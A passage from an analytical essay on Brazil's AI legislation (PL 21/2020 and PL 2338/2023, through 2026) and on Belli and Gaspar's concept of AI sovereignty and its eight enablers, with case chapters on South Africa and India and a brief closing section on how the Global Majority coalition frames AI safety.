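A duty to publish reasons for accepting or rejecting suggestions would address the problem the authors describe more directly than more hearings would. The EBIA consultation already had plenty of contributions, so more hearings alone wouldn't fix it. The remedy on liability is better targeted, and it doesn't call for the strictest rule everywhere. The authors also criticise Senate bill PL 5051/2019, which would have required human oversight of every automated decision, because many such decisions carry little risk.

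### The case for a light law

Supporters of PL 21/2020 thought a short law suited a technology that keeps changing. The Rio Times reported at the time that Luísa Canziani, the deputy who steered the bill through the Chamber, made this argument. Bismarck wanted to set out principles straight away, according to JURIST's *Brazil lawmakers approve bill regulating artificial intelligence* (2021).

The bill follows from that view. Authorities could write specific rules for AI only when "absolutely necessary", after a public consultation and an analysis of the likely effects. They would have to weigh a system's risks against its benefits and the risks of similar systems without AI. Companies could show compliance partly through codes of conduct, and the state would encourage sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision.

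This position has considerable merit. A health regulator probably understands diagnostic software better than a general AI agency would. The Collingridge dilemma also offers some support, because a few flexible rules are easier to correct than a detailed code if lawmakers misjudge AI. But a light law is cautious only if it leaves existing rights intact, so the bill's loose wording on discrimination and transparency weakens the supporters' case more than its brevity does.

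### How PL 2338/2023 differs

In May 2023 Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced a bill that came out of the jurists' commission. *Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (Pacheco, 2023) proposed classifying AI systems by risk, giving specific rights to the people they affect, and having an authority supervise and fine companies. According to the later work on AI sovereignty, such risk-based rules are necessary but not sufficient.

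The two bills would treat recruitment software differently. Under PL 21/2020, the developer would follow general principles, and an authority that found a high risk could ask the developer about its safety measures. PL 2338/2023 treats recruitment as a high-risk use from the start. The companies involved would have to assess the system's effects on people's rights, and a rejected applicant could ask for an explanation and contest the result.

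Belli, Gaspar and Curzi's article covers events only up to mid-2022, before this bill existed, and it is unclear whether Gaspar has published an assessment of it since. The article's criteria are still useful for judging the bill, but the conclusions that follow aren't Gaspar's.

The newer bill does much better on individual rights and liability. Pacheco's version made companies strictly liable for harm from high-risk systems and presumed fault for the others, so victims wouldn't face an impossible burden of proof. The text the Senate later passed leaves liability mainly to the consumer and civil codes, but has judges reverse the burden of proof when victims would struggle to meet it. This is weaker than Pacheco's version, but it still answers the authors' main objection.

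It also fits better with existing law. According to Data Privacy Brasil's *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, an analysis of the text before the final Senate vote, the bill exempts pre-market research and testing only if developers follow consumer, environmental and data protection law.

Participation improved less clearly. ITS Rio (2024), a technology policy institute, found participation in the Senate process but little diversity. There was also pressure for a weaker law. *The road to regulation of artificial intelligence* describes a rival Senate proposal without algorithmic impact assessments, which are studies of a system's likely effects. A risk-based law depends on these studies.

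### From the Senate to the Chamber

Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) reports that the Senate passed PL 2338/2023 on 10 December 2024, after nearly 200 proposed amendments. The committee vote five days earlier depended on a deal between government and opposition. Brasil de Fato reported that they disagreed over requirements for AI systems to respect the integrity of information and combat disinformation, and that the rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, removed some passages. PL 21/2020 lapsed on the day the newer bill passed, according to the Senado Federal.

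The bill then went to the Chamber, whose president, Hugo Motta, set up a special committee in April 2025 through an *Ato da Presidência* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025). Canziani, who had steered the lighter bill, chairs the committee, and Aguinaldo Ribeiro is the rapporteur, according to the *Plano de Trabalho* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025). The committee held 12 public hearings between May and September 2025, which Data Privacy Brasil (2025) summarised.

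The Chamber has not yet voted on the bill. On 9 June 2026 Motta ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro was still drafting his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). Motta also wanted to talk with the Senate first, Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. Those talks make sense because any changes by the Chamber would send the bill back to the Senate.

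In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported a further delay to the bill, until after the October elections. By 1 October the Chamber had attached 37 other proposals to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). The bill was still in the Chamber on 5 November, when Caldero described its progress in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026).

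In June, the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a separate bill on the rights of AI consumers (TeleSíntese, *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA*, 2026). The bill covers transparency, human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination. These provisions overlap with PL 2338/2023, so passing both bills without aligning them would recreate the problem that Belli and colleagues found in 2022.

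### Who would supervise AI

Brazil has no single AI regulator. The ANPD and sector regulators such as the central bank share the work, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Brazil*. PL 2338/2023 would create a national system for AI regulation and governance, the SIA, led by the ANPD. *Indicação nº 121/2025* (2025), from the Brazilian bar institute (IAB), describes a separate bill that the president sent to Congress on 8 December 2025 to establish that system. The president probably did this because, under the constitution, only the president can propose laws that give federal agencies new duties.

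This answers the complaint that nobody would be in charge. The ANPD has also become a full regulatory agency since the 2022 article, which helps its independence. It is unclear whether it has enough technical staff, and giving it responsibility for AI without more money would repeat the mistake the 2022 article warned about. The ANPD would also have to work with the sector regulators, and Gaspar already expects it to have disputes with them over personal data.

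### The main objections now

The fiercest dispute is about copyright. PL 2338/2023 would make companies pay rights holders when they train commercial AI systems on protected works, a requirement The Rio Times calls stricter than the rules in the European Union, Japan or the United States. Supporters see payment as essential for creators, while opponents expect it to push companies to develop AI elsewhere. PL 21/2020 took nearly the opposite position, allowing training on protected works as long as it didn't interfere with their normal commercial use. Belli, Gaspar and Curzi don't discuss that provision, so their criteria are little help on copyright.

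Copyright scholars Rocha de Souza and Schirru support the newer bill's aims of paying authors, protecting research and promoting innovation, but they think the bill as drafted wouldn't achieve them. They want changes before it becomes law.

Business critics also dispute that the bill would give companies legal certainty. In May, Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026), a São Paulo business newspaper, published a warning that the Senate's text could create uncertainty instead of the predictability it is meant to provide. In *Regulation Won't Hold Back AI Innovation in Brazil*, Data Privacy Brasil rejects the idea that regulation and innovation are incompatible. Both sides have a point. Companies can plan around strict duties more easily than unclear ones, but Congress has not yet decided what the duties will be.

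## AI sovereignty and the Internet Governance Forum volumes

Brazil could pass a good AI law and still depend on foreign chips, models and cloud services. Belli developed the idea of AI sovereignty with that problem in mind. He counts a law on AI's risks as only one of eight things a country has to get right. He and Gaspar brought the idea to a wider audience through the volumes they edit for the DAIG Coalition.

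### How the coalition makes its volumes

The coalition began at a data governance school that CTS-FGV hosted in April 2023. Participants agreed there was no suitable place to discuss data and AI from the Global South's point of view. The IGF's *Dynamic Coalition on Data and Artificial Intelligence Governance (DC-DAIG)* lists Belli and Ana Brian Nougrères, the United Nations special rapporteur on the right to privacy, as its chairs. The members include academics, regulators from several Latin American countries, the Brazilian consumer group IDEC, and employees of Meta, Lenovo and the online retailer Mercado Livre.

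Each volume starts with a call for papers. The coalition presents the resulting report at the IGF's annual meeting, people there comment on it, and a revised version goes to the publisher Springer. For the first volume, Belli and Gaspar say they incorporated all the comments, but the book has no section recording them, so readers can't tell which changes came from the forum. The book grew from 22 chapters in the 2023 draft to 24 in the 2025 pre-print. It gained a chapter on EU policy, one on regulation in Africa and a conclusion by the editors, and lost a chapter on AI in corporate governance that the preface still describes.

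The "Official Outcome" label refers only to the coalition, so it would be wrong to cite a chapter as the United Nations' position on AI. According to a second disclaimer in the 2023 draft, the book doesn't represent FGV's position either.

### The eight enablers, applied to Brazil

At a conference of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, in May 2023, Belli defined AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to "understand, muster and develop" AI systems while keeping control, agency and self-determination over them. In his chapter of the revised volume, he changed the three verbs to "understand, develop and regulate". Under the new wording, a country that imports most of its AI but governs it well has some claim to AI sovereignty.

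The Key AI Sovereignty Enablers (KASE) are the areas in which a country needs that capacity. Belli applies them to Brazil, using information up to about mid-2024.

| Enabler | What it requires | Belli's assessment of Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Plentiful, varied data, and control over how organisations collect, store and transfer them | Good data protection and open data rules, but timid enforcement; a few foreign platforms collect most personal data |
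| Algorithmic models | Domestic research and software, proprietary or open source | The government promoted open-source software from 2003 and reversed course in 2016 |
| Computing capacity | Chips, data centres, and cloud services that obey national law | An AI plan worth about $4 billion; the government cancelled the sale of Ceitec, the region's only chip producer |
| Meaningful connectivity | Reliable, affordable access to the whole internet | Twice as many people online as a decade earlier, but most mainly use a few apps |
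| Electric power | A stable and sustainable supply | Renewables cover 70–80% of needs, but dry years can raise prices |
| Capacity building | Skilled AI workers and a population that understands the technology | A new digital education policy that neglects adults |
| Cybersecurity | Protection for AI systems and the infrastructure they run on | Many rules for single sectors, but no general law or agency |
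| AI-related risks | A workable law and a regulator able to apply it | A promising bill, but an under-resourced data protection authority |

Belli and Gaspar consider all eight equally important and think that neglecting one weakens the others. The best evidence for this is Belli's account of "zero-rating" in Brazil, where mobile operators sell plans with a small monthly data allowance but don't count the traffic of a few chosen apps, usually the biggest social networks. Belli cites 2021 IDEC research showing that more than 70% of connected Brazilians, and around 85% of those on lower incomes, mainly have access to the apps in such plans. Those apps then collect most of the data, so limited connectivity makes it hard for a Brazilian start-up to gather enough data to train a competing model, or enough users to test it on.

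This shows that the enablers affect each other, but not that they matter equally. A government with little money needs to know what to fix first, but KASE has no weights or minimum levels for the enablers. Belli describes the full set as an ideal that may not be feasible for every country, which makes the missing priorities a bigger problem.

Belli compares Brazil's $4 billion with the $290.8 billion that China put into semiconductor projects in 2021 and 2022. He also cites $280 billion for the American CHIPS and Science Act, although most of that was for general science and only about $53 billion was for semiconductors. Brazil can't match either country, so Belli's suggestion that it build on open-source models, which need less money and computing power, is probably more useful than his call for strength in every area.

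Belli is less convincing when he objects to the government's plan to expand the Santos Dumont supercomputer in Petrópolis. He says the city is far from both power plants and likely users, but a national grid can carry electricity there, and researchers can use a supercomputer remotely.

Belli's main institutional proposal is a permanent governance system for all eight enablers. The authorities responsible for each enabler would share information and coordinate with regulators of competition, consumer protection, energy, telecoms and finance. He finds no such coordination in Brazil's 2021 AI strategy.

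Belli and Gaspar want countries to trade and cooperate with as many partners as possible, on fair terms, and they reject "AI autarchy", in which a country makes everything itself. By that standard, a ministry that can move its systems between three foreign cloud providers may be more sovereign than one that owns a data centre but depends on a single supplier to run it.

### The dispute with NVIDIA and Oracle

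Belli and Gaspar complain that AI companies co-opted the term "AI sovereignty" after the forum's 2023 meeting. They accuse the chip designer NVIDIA and the cloud provider Oracle of arguing that governments need only buy their products to become sovereign. The two editors respond that buying these products may just make a government dependent on the seller.

The accusation fits Oracle better than NVIDIA. The Oracle text they quote invites customers to "achieve AI sovereignty" with the company's cloud service. NVIDIA's blog post of February 2024 defines sovereign AI as a nation's ability to produce AI with its own "infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks", which covers at least three of Belli's enablers. The definition leaves out regulation, and NVIDIA gains when countries build AI infrastructure, but meeting it takes more than buying a product. It is also unclear whether either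 company borrowed the idea from Belli. NVIDIA dates its programme for national AI to 2019.

The wider complaint has support outside the coalition. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes companies selling "sovereignty-as-a-service", including sovereign clouds and sovereign language models, and considers how this can exclude meanings of sovereignty that are harder to sell. One example would be public participation in decisions about AI, which no vendor can supply.

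### From transparency to accountability

Belli and Gaspar connect sovereignty with transparency and accountability, the other two ideas in the volume's title. A country can't regulate AI systems that nobody there understands, so it needs transparency. Once people know how a system works and what effects it has, auditors, regulators and courts can hold its makers and users accountable and give redress to anyone it harms.

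The editors add that transparency has to be "meaningful", with specific criteria for what an organisation discloses and in what form. They don't set out those criteria in their opening chapter, and in their conclusion they still list whom transparency is for and what it should cover as open questions. The answers depend on the case. Someone refused a loan needs to know the reason, and the source code would be of little use to them, while an auditor needs the system's error rates for different groups of applicants.

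Rolf Weber, a law professor at Zurich who contributed a chapter, is more sceptical of disclosure. He argues that too much information confuses people and eventually makes them stop taking it seriously, and he wants regulators to add auditability and observability. The editors already count auditability among the means of accountability, which narrows their disagreement with him.

In their concluding chapter, Belli and Gaspar describe three problems. Governments can use talk of sovereignty to justify trade restrictions or authoritarian AI. The concept of transparency remains too vague to apply. Accountability suffers from weak oversight, partly because so many companies contribute to one AI system that it is hard to say which is responsible.

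The editors' answer relies largely on technical standards, which would turn legal principles into instructions that developers can follow. Regulators would work on these standards with standards bodies, companies, academics and civil society. The editors also suggest that the coalition develop a general "Multistakeholder Framework" for sovereignty, transparency and accountability.

The editors acknowledge that talks between companies pursuing profit and campaigners pursuing rights can end in deadlock. But the chapter has no procedure for settling such disagreements, which a framework of this kind would need most. Michael Karanicolas, another contributor, warns that rules designed for a few powerful blocs often work poorly elsewhere. If those blocs dominate the standards bodies, the editors' remedy could deepen the dependence it is meant to reduce.

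### South Africa and India

Two chapters test KASE outside Brazil. Melody Musoni and Sizwe Snail ka Mtuze conclude that it "applies squarely" to South Africa. Their clearest example of a weak enabler is electricity, since daily power cuts limit both data centres and the hours when people can use AI. Connectivity is also weak. At the start of 2023, about 43.5 million of the country's 60 million people used the internet, and many of the rest couldn't afford it.

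Musoni and Snail ka Mtuze also show how South Africa's government changed its mind about controlling data. Its 2021 draft policy on data and cloud services emphasised local storage and state ownership of data generated in the country. After public criticism, the government moved towards data sharing in its 2024 policy and accepted that it might not be able to afford to own and run the data centres. They think KASE should also cover whether public digital systems can exchange data and whether there is a market for locally made AI. The second addition is valuable because a country could build up all eight enablers and still have no customers for its products.

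However, this test is not fully independent, because Snail ka Mtuze coordinates the coalition's work in Africa and is a visiting professor at CTS-FGV. It also shows only that the eight headings are convenient for describing South Africa. Finding out whether they are the right eight would require comparing countries to see whether those with stronger enablers have more control over their AI.

Divij Joshi, writing on India, is more critical. He calls KASE pragmatic and useful but doubts that sovereignty is enough to protect the people AI affects. Unlike Brazil, India did well on net neutrality, adopting strong rules in 2017 that restrict how operators favour some online services over others. Yet by March 2023 five companies had over 98% of India's broadband subscribers. The largest, Reliance Jio, is Indian, so replacing foreign companies with domestic ones doesn't by itself spread power more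 widely.

Joshi has the same worry about data. Indian policy documents treat citizens' data as a raw material for AI, and the country's 2023 data protection law exempts some publicly available personal data. A national champion could therefore train a model on people's data without giving them any say. Low-paid workers who label data or moderate content could be just as badly off under an Indian employer as under an American one. Joshi asks for an AI "stack" that includes fair labour practices and decisions by the communities affected. As a model, he points to indigenous data sovereignty, a body of work on how indigenous peoples can govern data about themselves.

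Joshi's objection is the most serious in the volume because it concerns the purpose of sovereignty, whereas Musoni and Snail ka Mtuze mainly want a longer list of enablers. Belli and Gaspar acknowledge in their opening chapter that labour practices, market concentration and community needs require further work. They could answer Joshi by making participation and working conditions part of every enabler, but they don't do so there.

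### *AI from the Global Majority*

The second volume gives more room to Joshi's concerns. "Global Majority" refers to the regions where most people live, here Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. According to the Internet Governance Forum's summary, the coalition argues that these regions should build a fair AI future from the ground up instead of having one imposed by the Global North. In the announcement that De Silva-Mitchell forwarded, Belli says the volume has 25 chapters and case studies from 16 countries. Its subjects include exploited labour in AI supply chains, discriminatory automated decisions and the environmental cost of data centres.

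Belli and Gaspar's chapter, "What Are We Debating and Why?", is an introduction of at most eight pages, according to the contents list from CyberBRICS (2026). Later chapters include one by Snail ka Mtuze, Masego Morige and Nzimande on South African AI law and one by Liu Zijing and colleagues on Chinese courts' use of large legal language models.

The coalition launched the report at the IGF's 2024 meeting in Riyadh. Panellists described shortages of infrastructure and trained people in Africa, opaque AI in China's courts and gaps in Russia's rules. These problems are quite different, which supports the editors' case for local solutions but makes a common position for the "Global Majority" harder to define. The contributors responded to an open call, so the 16 countries aren't a representative sample.

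One proposal at the launch was an AI agreement modelled on the Paris climate agreement, in which each country sets its own targets within a common treaty. This would leave room for local priorities but would also let a government promise very little. Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI governance* reports that the panel also discussed the exploitation of digital workers. One speaker, Ahmad Bhinder of the Digital Cooperation Organization, later co-wrote with Belli the 2026 report on cooperative digital sovereignty.

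### Is AI sovereignty an illusion?

By 2026 some scholars were making a more basic criticism of the idea. They argued that no country can have complete AI sovereignty, because the physical infrastructure spans the world and owning equipment isn't the same as being able to use it well. They would prefer governments to aim for resilience, the ability to withstand outside shocks. Belli (2026) reports and largely accepts this criticism in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, calling self-sufficiency "a logistical impossibility for most countries".

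He responds by making agency the goal. A state has agency if it can switch suppliers, impose conditions on them, adapt their technology and take part in making the rules. Interoperability helps because systems that work together are easier to replace. Openness helps because a country can modify open software. But Belli warns that large companies also absorb open components into their own products, and that a state without skilled staff can't check the code it uses.

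Belli then proposes three tests for any project described as sovereign. It should give the country more freedom to choose for itself, make it easier to leave a supplier, and stay open without exposing the country to new risks. A "national" AI system built on a model that a foreign company controls would probably fail the first two. He calls such branding "sovereignty-washing".

This is a good answer to the charge of illusion, but it makes sovereignty a matter of degree, which somebody then has to measure. Belli says metrics and audits are essential but doesn't provide any. *Sovereign AI* (2025) also places countries on a continuum. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) warns that a single score would hide the differences between kinds of sovereignty. It proposes checking who sets a system's purpose, which parts others supply or govern, and whether a ministry can evaluate the system without relying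 on the supplier. An auditor could answer those questions for a particular system.

For countries that can't afford much AI infrastructure, he recommends "cooperative digital sovereignty": shared computing facilities, joint purchasing and common standards, with help from development banks and bodies such as the Digital Cooperation Organization. The report he wrote with Bhinder for that organisation in August, which Gaspar reviewed, also discusses this idea. Pooling would solve the cost problem, but it requires a lot of trust between governments. Gaspar and Belli thought a BRICS data protection treaty highly unlikely, and if governments can't agree on rules for moving data, they may find it even harder to share the computers that process it.

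The list of enablers is also unsettled. The August report has twelve, but Belli's Carnegie article of 2 September goes back to eight and rewords some of them. Electric power becomes "energy and mineral resources", and AI-related risks become "AI safety frameworks". Labour and community decision-making, Joshi's main concerns, still have no enabler of their own.

### Safety and advanced AI

The new wording matches a change in the coalition's interests. On 18 July 2025, CTS-FGV hosted a one-day event called "AI Safety from the Global Majority", where companies including Meta and the Brazilian bank Nubank met regulators, diplomats and researchers. According to its *DAIG Activity Report 2025*, the coalition then chose "AI Safety and Security" as the subject of its 2026 report. The call for papers was open until 15 May 2026.

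Belli uses "safety" to mean making models robust, predictable and aligned with a country's own governance standards. Researchers who worry about advanced AI often use it to mean people's ability to keep control of systems more capable than themselves. If national standards don't test for this, a model could comply with all of them and people still might not be able to control it.

Gaspar's two chapters with Belli in *The Quest for AI Sovereignty* deal with bias, privacy, cyberattacks and governments that use AI supply chains as weapons. They don't discuss loss of control or catastrophe from advanced AI. The closest they come is a remark in the conclusion that AI systems' complexity and autonomy make accountability harder, and that most people and regulators can't foresee the systems' effects. Gaspar and Belli conclude from this that better oversight is needed, but they don't ask whether some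 systems might be too dangerous to build or release.
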